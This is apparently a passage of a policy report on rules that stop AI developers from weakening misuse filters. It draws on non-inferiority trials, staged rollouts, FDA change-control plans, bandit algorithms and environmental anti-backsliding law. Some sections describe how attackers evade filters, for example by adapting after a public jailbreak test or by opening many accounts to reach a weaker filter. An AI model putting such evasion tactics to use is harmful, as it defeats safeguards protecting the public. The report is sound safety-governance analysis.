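A poor test usually counts against the new product in an ordinary trial, but in its favour in a non-inferiority trial. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial that can't distinguish an effective drug from a useless one will probably find no difference between the new drug and the old. The new drug would fail an ordinary trial on that result, but it may pass a non-inferiority trial. A new filter could pass in the same way if the test attacks were so weak that both filters stopped all of them.

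European drug regulators suggest including a placebo group where possible, but giving patients a placebo is often unethical when a proven treatment exists. A developer doesn't have this problem in a laboratory. It can run the attacks on a model with no filter to check that they work, and on a filter it has deliberately weakened to miss 8% of them. If the test can't distinguish the weakened filter from the original, it can't show that the new filter is no less effective than the original.

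Running the test carelessly has a similar effect. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Switching makes the two groups more alike, as would a software error that sent a tenth of each filter's traffic to the other. If the old filter missed 4% and the new one 8%, the measured rates would be 4.4% and 7.6%, so the gap would shrink from 4 points to 3.2.

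The old safeguard also has to be worth matching. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that showing two unproven treatments to be equal usually adds little knowledge, and that looking for a treatment with a clear benefit is often better. Many AI safeguards are unproven too. If nobody has measured whether a monitoring system catches anything, a developer should compare the replacement with no monitoring at all.

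Even a proven safeguard's old test results may no longer apply. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* warns that a drug's advantage over a placebo may be smaller today than when researchers last measured it. A filter's advantage can shrink faster because attackers are trying to reduce it. This is another reason to test both filters on the same current attacks.

### Rare disasters and attackers who adapt

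Statisticians use the rule of three when a test finds no failures. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. After 300 attacks without a success, the limit is about 1%, because a filter that missed 1% of attacks would stop all 300 only about 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 attacks without a success, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million.

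Serious flaws can be so rare that even a large test is inconclusive. Anthropic's testers found only one serious flaw in its new filter, but a filter no better than the old design would have done this well about 12% of the time. A regulator who looked only at this count and allowed the usual 5% risk of error would have refused the replacement. The new filter would have narrowly failed even if the rule had allowed it a quarter more flaws than the old one. The developer would then have had to keep the old filter, which added more than 20 times as much computing, even though the new one did better on every other measure.

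Catastrophes are rarer still. Suppose the current safeguards would allow one disaster a century on average, and a cheaper set would allow two. The chance of a decade with no disaster is about 90% with the current set and 82% with the cheaper one, so ten years without a disaster would be almost no evidence of which set a developer was using. Developers have to count the test requests that the safeguards miss instead, and assume that fewer misses mean fewer disasters.

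Attackers create a different problem, which more trials don't solve. The formulas assume that the test attacks are a fair sample of those the filter will face. Unlike a disease in a medical trial, attackers look for whatever the test left out. If one method in a thousand works, a random sample of 300 will probably miss it, and the person who finds it will use it every time. In Anthropic's public test in February 2025, attackers had no complete success for five days and then four in two days. A developer can reduce the problem by giving skilled people the same time and rewards to break each filter, but the result still depends on who took part and which attacks they thought of.

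### How small losses build up

A replacement that passes a non-inferiority test may still be slightly worse than the old safeguard, and if it becomes the baseline for the next test, the losses can add up. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes this cycle in medicine, where researchers call it biocreep. With a margin of one percentage point, ten replacements could raise a filter's miss rate from 4% to 14%, even though each was within the margin of the one before.

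Medical researchers see the danger in fields with many similar products. The review of heart trials raises it for successive generations of stents and artificial valves. *A victim of its own progress* raises it for migraine drugs, and recommends basing margins partly on the trials that first compared the original drug with a placebo. The observational study of registered and published trials concludes that the choice of margin doesn't protect against degradation on average. It notes that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the expense of very large trials. An AI developer would also be tempted to choose wide margins to save money on testing.

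One remedy is to compare every replacement with the original safeguard. If the original missed 4% and the margin is one percentage point, no replacement may miss more than 5%, however many came before it. But a fixed floor like this protects only the original level, so a developer that had improved its filter could give up all the gains and still pass.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated both problems for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured the share of ill patients the software identified and the share of healthy patients it cleared. An updated version could be up to five percentage points worse on either measure but had to be better on at least one.

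In one simulation, each update made the software 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so both were 1.25 points lower after two updates. A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version kept approving them, and the software ended up significantly worse on both measures. Similarly, a developer could accept a few more missed attacks in exchange for fewer false refusals, then do the reverse, and eventually have a filter with more of both.

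In another simulation, the updates improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Comparing each update with the original did worst here, about as badly as approving everything, because a version could lose most of the earlier gains and still match the original. The policy that had failed in the first simulation performed best on average. Comparing each update with every previously approved version controlled the drift without blocking many good updates. For AI safeguards, that last policy is close to a moving floor with a margin.

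Feng and colleagues also dealt with updates that pass by luck. Suppose a developer submits 20 filters that are each just bad enough that they should fail, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. Software is easy to update, so a developer could try this many in a few months. Two of the simulated policies therefore set a total allowance for errors. Each test used up some of the allowance, and the developer got that share back once the test was old enough. If the allowance never recovered, almost nothing could pass after a while, which statisticians call "alpha-death". One policy also restored some of the allowance when an update proved clearly better than the previous benchmark.

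These policies work well only if conditions are fairly stable. Feng and colleagues warn that if the ranking of versions keeps changing, even defining a bad approval becomes hard, since a version that looks bad this month may look good the next. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses changing data, which the earlier guarantees did not cover because they assumed that the data always came from the same source. Misuse filters normally face changing conditions, so a regulator would have to rerun the old versions against new attacks before comparing them.

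A developer with several candidates can avoid part of the problem by testing them all together. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes this approach for treatments of different lengths. Researchers compare all the lengths in a single trial, instead of testing a shorter course, making it the new standard and then testing a still shorter one. A developer could likewise test ten candidate filters against the original at once, though this doesn't help with candidates that engineers invent later.

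### Running the old and new safeguards together

A developer can gather evidence about a new filter while the old one still protects the public. In the safest arrangement, both filters check every request, but only the old one can block it. The new filter's decisions go into a log, and staff review the cases where the two disagree.

Running both filters on the same requests can show which is better, even though nobody knows which harmful requests both missed, because those count equally against each filter. Suppose that in one month the new filter flags 300 harmful requests that the old one missed, and the old one flags 100 that the new one missed. The new filter would have stopped 200 more, however many got past both. Staff still have to confirm that the flagged requests were harmful.

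The developer has to pay to run both filters during the trial. If the new filter is cheaper than the old one by as much as Anthropic's was, most of the cost will come from running the old one. The trial may also take too long. If a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, the trial will reach the 4,750 it needs in about two weeks. If the service receives ten serious requests about weapons a month, the trial will take almost 40 years, so the developer would have to use simulated attacks.

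The developer also can't learn from real users' requests how attackers would respond to the new filter, because those attackers are trying to get past the old one. When the old filter stops a conversation, the developer never sees what the user would have tried next. A trial of this kind can reveal ordinary mistakes and false refusals, but someone still has to attack the new filter directly.

The developer could instead let both filters block requests during the trial. This would increase protection, since each filter could stop harmful requests that the other missed. But harmless requests would also have to get past both filters, which would annoy more customers. A moving floor would also have to exempt the combination, or the developer could never switch off the old filter.

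### Starting small

The next step is to replace the old filter with the new one for a small share of users, and expand if nothing goes wrong. Suppose 10,000 harmful requests arrive each month and the new filter gets 1% of the traffic. If it misses 8% instead of 4%, it lets through four extra harmful requests a month. With 10% of the traffic it lets through 40 extra, compared with 400 after a full launch.

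The developer learns more slowly for the same reason. At 10% of the traffic, the new filter receives 1,000 harmful requests a month, so collecting the 4,750 needed for a test of two equal filters would take almost five months. It might make sense, then, to do most of the measuring in the laboratory and use the staged launch to catch faults that appear only in real use.

Automatic reversal limits the damage further, though it can't undo a leak that has already happened. The developer decides in advance what will bring the old filter back, for example ten confirmed misses in a week or an hour in which the new filter produces no log. The computer then switches back without waiting for a manager's approval. The developer has to keep the old filter updated and ready to run, and something other than the new filter has to detect the misses.

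Attackers may also look for accounts with the weaker filter. If the developer assigns 1% of accounts to it at random, someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one of them. The developer can avoid this by starting with vetted customers, but they are unlikely to attack the filter, so the developer would learn little about how well it resists attacks.

A ratchet rule has to let a developer undo a replacement. If the rule raised its minimum standard on the new filter's first day, the developer could not return to the old filter, even if staff had begun to suspect a hidden flaw in the new one. The old filter should remain the baseline until the launch is complete.

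### Agreeing on changes in advance

Developers could also settle the tests and permitted changes before they have a particular replacement to defend. American law has allowed this for medical devices since December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA along with its device. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

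The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, explains how to write a plan for devices that use AI. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, describes how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The guidance is not binding, but if a manufacturer departs from an approved plan, its device generally becomes illegal to sell.

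The tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This guards against biocreep, in which small losses add up over successive versions, and against losing earlier gains. The manufacturer has to set the pass mark in advance and keep the test data away from the people training the software. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't introduce the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

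In one of the agency's invented examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer has a plan to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its ability to detect unstable patients within a set margin of the original device's. The retrained version meets this condition, so the manufacturer can introduce it without a new application. In a variation, the retrained software also turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this ability because the plan didn't cover it.

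The law contains a further protection against biocreep. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. The manufacturer must compare its device with the version of the earlier device that the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. It can use a modified version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

A plan for a misuse filter might let a developer retrain the filter on new attacks, adjust its blocking threshold within a fixed range and replace its first screening stage. On a secret set of attacks, each version's miss rate would have to be within one percentage point of the original's and no worse than the last version's. Dropping a topic or switching to a different kind of safeguard would need new approval. The developer could then make routine changes quickly but could not choose the test after seeing the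 results.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI, based on one researcher's judgment, and singles out these plans for praise because they define the limits of acceptable change in advance. Rost also warns that the FDA monitors devices less well after approval than it reviews them beforehand, and that staff cuts of about 15% may reduce its capacity. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025. None were generative, and most do narrow tasks that its reviewers can still assess.

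The comparison with AI safeguards is fairly close on procedure but weaker on content. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, but an attacker may force a change that nobody foresaw. If the plan doesn't cover the repair, the developer needs an emergency exception or has to wait. The secret attacks would also go out of date, so the plan would need a rule for replacing them. And no agency yet has the authority to approve such a plan for misuse filters, or to take a product off the market, as the FDA can, if the developer ignores the plan.

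### Exploring on a budget

Computer scientists have studied how to try new options while limiting the total loss. In a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs it doesn't know. It has to try the options to learn about them, but every try on a bad one costs something. A conservative bandit algorithm also has a baseline, such as a company's existing strategy, and must keep its total performance close to what the baseline would have achieved:

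total so far ≥ (1 − tolerated loss) × baseline's total so far

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) describes the tolerated loss as a measure of how much risk a manager will accept. A small value forces the algorithm to rely mostly on the baseline, and a larger one lets it explore more.

Suppose harmful requests arrive in batches of 100, the old filter stops 96 of each batch, and the rule tolerates stopping up to 1% fewer in total than the old filter would have. The developer is confident that the new filter stops at least 92, so trying it on one batch could let through four more harmful requests. Each batch run through the old filter adds just under one request to the allowance, so the algorithm can first try the new filter on the fifth batch. In the worst case, the two filters will then have stopped 476 requests, just above the required 475.2. If the new filter turns out to stop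 98, the gain increases the allowance and the algorithm can use the new filter more often.

If the developer knows nothing about the new filter, it must allow that the filter might stop no requests. The algorithm then has to use the old filter for 99 batches before it can try the new one on a single batch. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) identifies a very long initial period on the baseline as a practical weakness of an earlier method. A version given the true payoffs for checking the limit did almost as well as an algorithm with no limit, so most of the lost performance came from uncertainty about whether exploring was safe. Laboratory tests could reduce that uncertainty before the first live trial.

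Staying with the baseline doesn't reduce uncertainty about an alternative much. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* notes that data from the existing strategy may reveal little about the alternatives. For filters, a developer can solve this by running both on the same requests, so it may not need a bandit algorithm. A bandit algorithm makes more sense for safeguards that can't easily run together, such as two procedures for vetting customers.

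A stricter limit would forbid any result worse than the baseline's at any time. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concludes that such a condition is desirable in principle but impossible to achieve for algorithms that learn through a series of connected decisions. Anyone who learns by trying something new will sometimes do worse, if only by chance. A ratchet rule that allowed no loss would therefore rule out live trials, leaving only laboratory tests and parallel runs in which the old safeguard keeps control.

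Every version also requires feedback on how well the algorithm's choices worked. A shop knows whether a customer bought something, but a developer may never learn that someone used its model to plan an attack. If the developer counts only the misses it discovers, a filter whose misses are hard to detect will look good and get more of the traffic.

A limit on total performance also lets good periods offset bad ones, so a developer could build up its allowance during a quiet year and use it on a risky trial. This may be acceptable for spam, where blocking a thousand extra messages can make up for missing a thousand others, but blocking a thousand minor requests about biology doesn't make up for helping one person build a weapon. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) proposes a separate minimum for each episode, so the algorithm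 can't carry its allowance over from one episode to the next. But the minimum applies to expected performance, so an episode's actual result can still fall below it.

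## What no-backsliding rules have done in other fields

Supporters of a ratchet rule expect it to hold even after a safeguard becomes expensive to keep, while opponents expect it to discourage developers from adopting safeguards. Experience with AI is too short to test either claim. But American law has restricted backsliding on water pollution and appliance efficiency since the 1980s, and France has had a general ban on weakening environmental protection since 2016. Economists have also studied how landowners behave when they could lose the use of their land for sheltering an endangered bird.

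### Limits on water pollution

Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge into a river, and the permit limits how much of each pollutant it may release. A permit lasts up to five years, and the owner might ask for looser limits at renewal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already restricted such requests before 1987, when Congress added a ban on looser limits to the act as section 402(o).

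The ban in section 402(o) covers two kinds of limit. Officials set the first kind where the EPA had no national standard for an industry, using their own judgment of what the available technology could achieve. If the EPA later publishes a weaker national standard, the plant generally can't switch to it. The second kind is based on how clean the water has to be for uses such as fishing and swimming. As an AI version of the first kind, if a regulator required a developer's misuse filter to miss no more than 4% of harmful requests and a later national standard allowed 8%, a rule like section 402(o) would hold the developer to 4%.

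Section 402(o) lists six exceptions. In 1989, Elder explained to the EPA's regional offices and the states how these work, in *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules*. One exception is for plants that have obtained certain modifications or variances under other parts of the act, and the table shows the other five.

| Exception | When it applies | Restrictions |
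|---|---|---|
| **Altered facility** | Material and substantial changes to the plant justify a looser limit | The changes must have taken place |
| **New information** | Officials learn something that justifies a looser limit | New regulations, guidance and test methods don't count; for limits based on water quality, total pollution must fall |
| **Technical mistake** | Officials made a technical error or misread the law when they set the limit | Doesn't apply to limits based on water quality |
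| **Events beyond the owner's control** | Something like a natural disaster gives good cause | No remedy is reasonably available |
| **Treatment that falls short** | The owner installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still missed the limit | The new limit can't be looser than the level the plant actually achieved |

None of these exceptions applies just because treatment costs too much. The last one also deals with a problem AI developers will face, which is that a safeguard may not work as well as hoped. If a developer had promised a filter that missed 2% of harmful requests, and the filter missed 3% despite proper maintenance, a similar exception would relax the limit to 3% but no further.

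Limits based on water quality can also be loosened under a separate test. If the water already meets its standard, a state may loosen a limit as long as it follows its own policy for protecting clean water. If the water doesn't meet its standard, the state may loosen only limits that came from a calculated pollution budget, and the water must still be able to reach the standard. Congress had combined House and Senate bills to write the section, which left it unclear whether an owner had to satisfy both this test and one of the listed exceptions. The EPA decided that either was enough. Elder reasoned that requiring both would have made part of the law useless, but the EPA's choice also made the ban considerably easier to avoid.

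Whichever route the owner takes, the new limit can't be weaker than the national technology standard for the industry, and it can't cause the water to violate its quality standard. Elder gives the example of a factory whose permit allows 1,000 milligrams of suspended solids per litre, but which discharges 6,000 even though it runs its equipment properly. The state can't raise the limit to 6,000, because the river is already too dirty and will stay that way unless the factory meets its existing limit. This is so even though 6,000 would satisfy the national standard and the exception for treatment that falls short would seem to apply. The state's remaining option is to decide that the river no longer has to be clean enough for its current use, if the rules on changing uses allow it.

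In another example, a sewage works meets its ammonia limit and learns from new data on the river's flow that a looser limit would do no harm. It can't use the exception for new information, because total pollution would rise. It may still get the looser limit under the separate test for clean water.

The ban holds a factory to its permitted limit, not its actual performance. A factory with a limit of 1,000 that manages 400 can go back to 1,000 without permission, so it has little reason to hide how well it can do. But it does have a reason to challenge a new limit early. According to Elder, the ban covers an unchallenged limit even before it takes effect, but not a limit that is on hold while the owner disputes it.

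Nobody appears to have published a national count of how often officials use the exceptions. States issue most of the permits, and the reasons for loosening a plant's limit may appear only in that plant's paperwork. The ban has survived for almost 40 years, but this could be either because officials enforce it strictly or because they grant exceptions often enough to keep polluters from demanding its repeal.

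### Efficiency standards for appliances

The ban on weakening American appliance standards has fewer exceptions and a better-known record. Under 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), the energy secretary may not amend a standard to let a product use more energy or be less efficient. For showerheads, taps and toilets, the ban also covers water use. Each new standard becomes the minimum for the next, but the ban binds the regulator, not the manufacturers. A company can stop making its most efficient refrigerator as long as its other models meet the standard.

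The best-known test of the ban concerned central air conditioners. Regulators rate these by their seasonal energy efficiency ratio (SEER), the cooling a unit provides over a season divided by the electricity it uses. ENR's *Federal Court Overturns DOE Air Conditioner Standard* reports that the Energy Department published a standard of 13 on January 22, 2001, up from about 10. The Clinton administration had written the standard but left office two days before it was published. The Bush administration delayed it and in 2002 replaced it with a standard of 12. For the same cooling, a unit rated 13 uses about 23% less electricity than one rated 10, and a unit rated 12 uses about 17% less.

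Environmental and consumer groups and the attorneys general of ten states sued, according to BuildingGreen's *Court Rules for Air Conditioner Efficiency*. The department argued that it could decide when the ban began to apply to a standard, and could weaken the standard until then. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004). Columbia Law School's *NRDC v. Abraham* summarises the ruling as barring the department from reducing a standard once it has published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The standard of 13 took effect in 2006.

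The ban therefore held even though the federal government wanted a weaker standard and the industry objected to the cost. The manufacturers' trade body had argued that in too many states the savings on electricity would not make up for the higher price, according to Supply House Times' *Air Conditioner Standard Set at 13 SEER*. The trade body also warned that people would keep older units that used more electricity, and that some poor or elderly people might go without cooling. The warning about older units resembles Huber's complaint that strict rules for new products keep old ones in use. The ruling was about the department's legal powers and did not show that the trade body was wrong about buyers.

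Because publication was irreversible, an outgoing administration could bind its successor by publishing a standard in its last days, and a miscalculation could become permanent. In 2016 the department began posting each finished standard for several weeks before publishing it, so that people could point out errors. The next administration then declined to publish four standards that had gone through this process. States and environmental groups sued again, and in 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had to publish them.

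Officials have also weakened a standard without changing its number. American law limits a showerhead to 2.5 gallons of water a minute. In 2020 the Energy Department kept the limit but redefined a showerhead so that each nozzle in a multi-nozzle unit counted separately, which would let a unit with three nozzles use 7.5 gallons a minute. The Biden administration restored the stricter definition in 2021, and the second Trump administration repealed it in 2025. An AI developer could do something similar with a filter that is allowed to miss up to 4% of harmful requests. If the developer switched from counting conversations to counting individual messages, the same filter could appear to miss a much smaller share.

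### The attempt to withdraw standards in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Energy Department went further and proposed rescinding standards for many products altogether. *Biden's DOE Set Invasive Rules Over Your Stove, Furnace, and Washer*, in The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, puts the number at 17. It quotes Joanna Mauer of the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which supports the standards, as saying that none of these proposals had become final. On November 6, 2026, *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026) still described the department as considering the cutbacks. The old standards therefore remained in place about 18 months after the proposals.

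The ban may be one reason for the delay. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration moves to gut energy efficiency rules for home appliances* counts 16 categories of product and reports that a group of Democratic-led states is ready to sue if the department completes the rollback. The law forbids a weaker "amended" standard, so the department could argue that repealing a standard does not amend it. Opponents could reply that the ban would be pointless if the government could avoid it by repealing a standard entirely. Lev and colleagues report that the department also proposed to withdraw its earlier decisions that the programme covers certain products. If that is legal, it could exempt those products from the ban.

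Some of the resistance came from the companies the standards restrict. Trade groups said manufacturers had already invested heavily in more efficient products, and that a rollback would put them at a disadvantage. This gives some support to the commitment argument, since a rule that companies expect to last can give some of them a reason to want it kept. An AI company that had spent heavily on filters might likewise oppose a change that let its rivals do without them.

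The ban has not stopped people from challenging the standards in court. In June 2026 the Supreme Court threw out a lower court's decision upholding standards for furnaces and commercial water heaters, and sent the case back without ruling on the standards themselves. *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances* (Farah, 2026) reports that in August an appeals court ordered the department to reconsider its 2024 standard for ovens, stoves and cooktops. A ban on weakening a standard can't protect one that a court finds unlawful for some other reason.

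The department can also stop enforcing a standard without repealing it. In May 2026 it said it would not seek civil penalties under the commercial water heater standards for equipment made before October 6, 2027. Congress can change the ban itself. A bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in August would void the furnace and water heater standards. It would also allow weaker standards if the department had "clear and convincing evidence" that they were necessary for certain reasons, such as keeping out foreign competitors. The bill had no cosponsors and no scheduled committee vote when The Western Journal reported on it.

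Another proposal would leave existing standards alone but make future ones harder to write. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) calls it a permanent end to mandates that raise costs. According to the National Law Review's *DOE Proposes Significant Changes to Energy Conservation Standards Rulemaking Process* (2026), the department would have to follow fixed steps when tightening a standard but would keep more freedom in other cases. For many products, a new standard would also have to cut energy use by at least 10% over 30 years or save a very large amount of energy. Combined with the ban on weakening standards, the proposal could keep them close to their current levels.

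An April 2025 presidential order requires the Department of Energy to put expiry dates on many of its regulations, including those under the 1987 appliance law. A regulation would then lapse unless officials extended it, which is the reverse of a ratchet. The department tried to introduce these dates without the usual full procedure, but withdrew the rule on July 9, 2026 after critical comments. According to The National Law Review's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a nearly identical proposal is still open.

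The record so far suggests that the ban works well when an official openly replaces a standard with a weaker one, but it is less reliable against changes to definitions, coverage or enforcement. Its success in court also depended on states and private groups being allowed to sue, because the government that wanted the weaker air conditioner standard also ran the programme.

### France's principle of non-regression

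France applies the idea to environmental law as a whole. A 2016 biodiversity law added a principle of non-regression to the environmental code. Under this principle, the protection that environmental laws and regulations provide may only improve, in light of current scientific and technical knowledge. Because it appears in an ordinary statute, it binds ministers when they issue decrees but can't stop parliament from passing a weaker law.

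In a 2017 case, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, set out how it judges whether protection has fallen. The association Fédération Allier Nature had challenged a decree that, for some kinds of project, replaced automatic environmental assessments with a case-by-case decision on whether one was necessary. The court accepted the change because any project likely to have significant effects would still need an assessment.

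The decree also exempted some projects from assessment completely. The court said this was lawful only if such projects were unlikely to have significant effects on the environment or human health, given their nature, size and location and the current state of knowledge. It struck down exemptions for small motor sports grounds and some small leisure facilities. In 2019 it used the same test against exemptions for clearing forest in French Guiana.

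The court considers how much protection remains, not whether each procedure is kept. In 2018, for example, it let the government drop the separate building permit for wind farms, which still had to comply with planning rules and obtain an environmental permit. This is close to comparing whole sets of safeguards. A similar test for AI would let a regulator replace automatic safety testing of every model with a screening that selected the risky ones for testing. The regulator could exempt small models from testing only if they were unlikely to cause significant harm.

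The principle did not stop parliament itself from making exceptions. The 2016 law had also banned neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees, from 2018. In 2020 a virus spread by aphids ruined much of the sugar beet crop, and parliament allowed beet growers to use the insecticides again under temporary exemptions until 2023. The Constitutional Council, which reviews new laws, upheld the exemptions. In 2025 the Council struck down an exemption that had no time limit and covered every kind of crop, but it based that decision on the environmental charter in France's constitution, which parliament can't change by ordinary law, rather than on the principle.

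Anthropic's promise of "equally or more robust measures" has the same weakness as the French statute, because the board that adopted it can also remove it. A ratchet rule is most likely to last when the people it burdens don't have the power to change it.

### Landowners who cut their trees early

The best evidence that lasting obligations can discourage protection comes from the pine forests of North Carolina. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird, nests in living pines that are usually more than 70 years old. Under the US Endangered Species Act, once the birds have settled on someone's land, the owner may not damage their habitat. Guidelines from 1985 required private owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony, at a cost later estimated at $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. These restrictions didn't apply to forests without woodpeckers, so an owner could avoid them by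 cutting the pines before any birds arrived.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, modelled the owner's choice. In their model, an owner who cares only about money cuts early if

γ × δ × (B_D − B_A) > C_D

Here γ is the chance that woodpeckers will move in if the forest is left standing, and δ is the chance that officials will then find them. B_D is what the owner would earn from the timber, and B_A is what the land could still earn under the restrictions, such as from selling pine needles as mulch. C_D is the cost of cutting before the trees are ready. Suppose the restrictions would cost the owner $80,000, officials would find the birds 90% of the time, and cutting early costs $10,000. With a 5% chance of woodpeckers, the expected loss from waiting is $3,600, so the owner waits. That loss rises to $14,400 if the chance is 20%, so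 the owner cuts.

To test this, Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 privately owned plots of forest, which inspectors visited in the mid-1980s and again around 1990. Owners cut the trees on 385 of the plots between the two visits. For each plot, the economists counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles, and used the counts as a measure of how likely the birds were to arrive. They also adjusted for the age, species and value of the trees, the quality of the land and the type of owner.

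Owners with many woodpecker colonies nearby were more likely to cut their trees. For a 50-year-old forest with no colonies within 15 miles, the estimated chance of a harvest during the period was 44.1%. With 171 colonies in that radius, typical of the area with the most birds, it was 50.9%. Owners in that area also cut their trees about two and a half to three years earlier than owners in areas with few birds. Lueck and Michael think this difference more likely reflects a few owners changing their plans drastically than everyone cutting a little sooner. If a tenth of owners cut at 40 years instead of 70, for example, the average would fall by three years.

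They estimate that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of mature pine to avoid the restrictions. Under ideal conditions, that land could have housed 25 to 76 colonies. In the Sandhills, the part of the state with the most woodpeckers, the cutting removed habitat for 21 to 67 potential colonies. Only 84 colonies had lived on private land there in the early 1980s.

The evidence is good but not conclusive. The count of colonies within 5 miles gave the weakest result, which was not statistically significant, though one might expect the nearest colonies to have the strongest effect. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of the closest plots already had woodpeckers, so their owners couldn't legally cut. Most of the birds also lived in one area, so some other difference between that area and the rest of the state may explain part of the pattern.

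Other research points the same way. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to cut everything at once. Byl's *Toward More Effective Endangered Species Regulation* (2015) estimated that having woodpeckers nearby made owners 25% more likely to harvest mature pines. List, Margolis and Osgood's *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (2006) studied land near Tucson, Arizona, after officials published a map of proposed habitat for an endangered owl. Its preferred estimate was that the map brought development forward by about a year. An early paper, Michael's *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998), had more mixed results. It found that timber companies responded to the risk of restrictions but other private owners didn't.

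Lueck and Michael warn that none of this shows whether the act helped or harmed the woodpecker overall. The act also stopped owners who already had birds from cutting their trees, and nobody knows how many of those trees they would otherwise have cut. Judging an AI ratchet would likewise require counting both the safeguards the rule led developers to keep and those it deterred them from adopting, and the second group would be almost impossible to observe.

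Like the forest owner, a developer under a moving floor could create a lasting obligation by improving protection today. But the owner could lose most of the timber's value, whereas the developer would usually lose only the safeguard's running cost. The developer may also gain from a better filter if it prevents a scandal or wins over cautious customers, while the owner got almost nothing in return for the woodpeckers. The discouraging effect could therefore be smaller for safeguards than for pine trees, though it might still matter for expensive safeguards that mainly benefit the public.

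### Agreements that let owners return to a baseline

Federal officials responded to the problem in 1995 by creating Safe Harbor Agreements, starting in the North Carolina Sandhills. An owner who signs one agrees to look after the habitat of the birds already on the land. In return, the owner takes on no further duties if more birds arrive. An owner who starts with three colonies and ends up with seven has to protect only the original three, and may cut the trees that the other four depend on. A similar rule for AI safeguards would hold a developer to a fixed baseline instead of raising the requirement each time its safeguards improved.

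The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2015) counted more than 400 landowners who had enrolled almost 2.5 million acres for the woodpecker. Its *Fish and Wildlife Service and Partners Celebrate 20th Anniversary* (2015) gives a total across all species of more than 600 owners and 5.2 million acres in 26 states. In 2024 the service merged these agreements with a similar scheme under a new name but kept their basic terms.

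Enrolment alone doesn't show that the agreements changed anything, because the owners who volunteered might have kept their trees anyway. Byl (2019) tried to allow for this in *Perverse Incentives and Safe Harbors in the Endangered Species Act* by comparing harvests on enrolled land with harvests on similar land outside the programme. Enrolled owners were 7 to 13 percentage points less likely to cut. This reduction is at least as large as the increase of about seven points that Lueck and Michael attributed to nearby woodpeckers, though the two studies used different data and methods. Matching also can't remove every difference between volunteers and other owners.

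In *How effective is the Safe Harbor program*, Smith, Brust and colleagues (2018) followed 55 woodpecker territories in the Sandhills between 1980 and 2014, 30 of them on enrolled land. Over the 19 years after the programme began, the estimated chance that birds would abandon a territory rose from 6% to 20% on land outside the programme but stayed close to zero on enrolled land.

But woodpeckers on enrolled land did not raise more young. Smith and colleagues suspect that forest quality didn't improve much, because owners could choose from a list of measures and there was little money for the more demanding ones. The main measure was installing artificial nesting holes, which 87% of territories on enrolled land received, compared with 68% of the others. This difference may explain why birds on enrolled land stayed. The agreements seem to have removed a reason to destroy habitat, but they gave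 owners little reason to improve it. In a computer-based experiment for his dissertation, Byl found that strong financial incentives worked best.

A regulator could offer AI developers a similar bargain by setting a fixed minimum standard and letting them drop an experimental safeguard later, as long as they still met that standard. In exchange, developers might have to share their results so that other companies could learn whether the safeguard worked.

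### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

Outsiders could detect violations of the environmental rules and take them to court. American factories have to report what they discharge, citizens can sue polluters, and anyone could read the new air conditioner standard in the Federal Register. But a developer that weakens a misuse filter may leave no public trace, and people outside the company usually have no right to challenge the change. An AI law that copied the wording of the appliance ban without giving anyone the information needed to enforce it and the right to do so would probably be much weaker than the original.

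The older rules also covered quantities that people could measure the same way every year. If a new test would change an appliance's measured efficiency, the Energy Department, under American law, runs products that barely meet the old standard through the new test and uses their average result as the new standard. A manufacturer therefore can't gain from an easier test or lose from a harder one.

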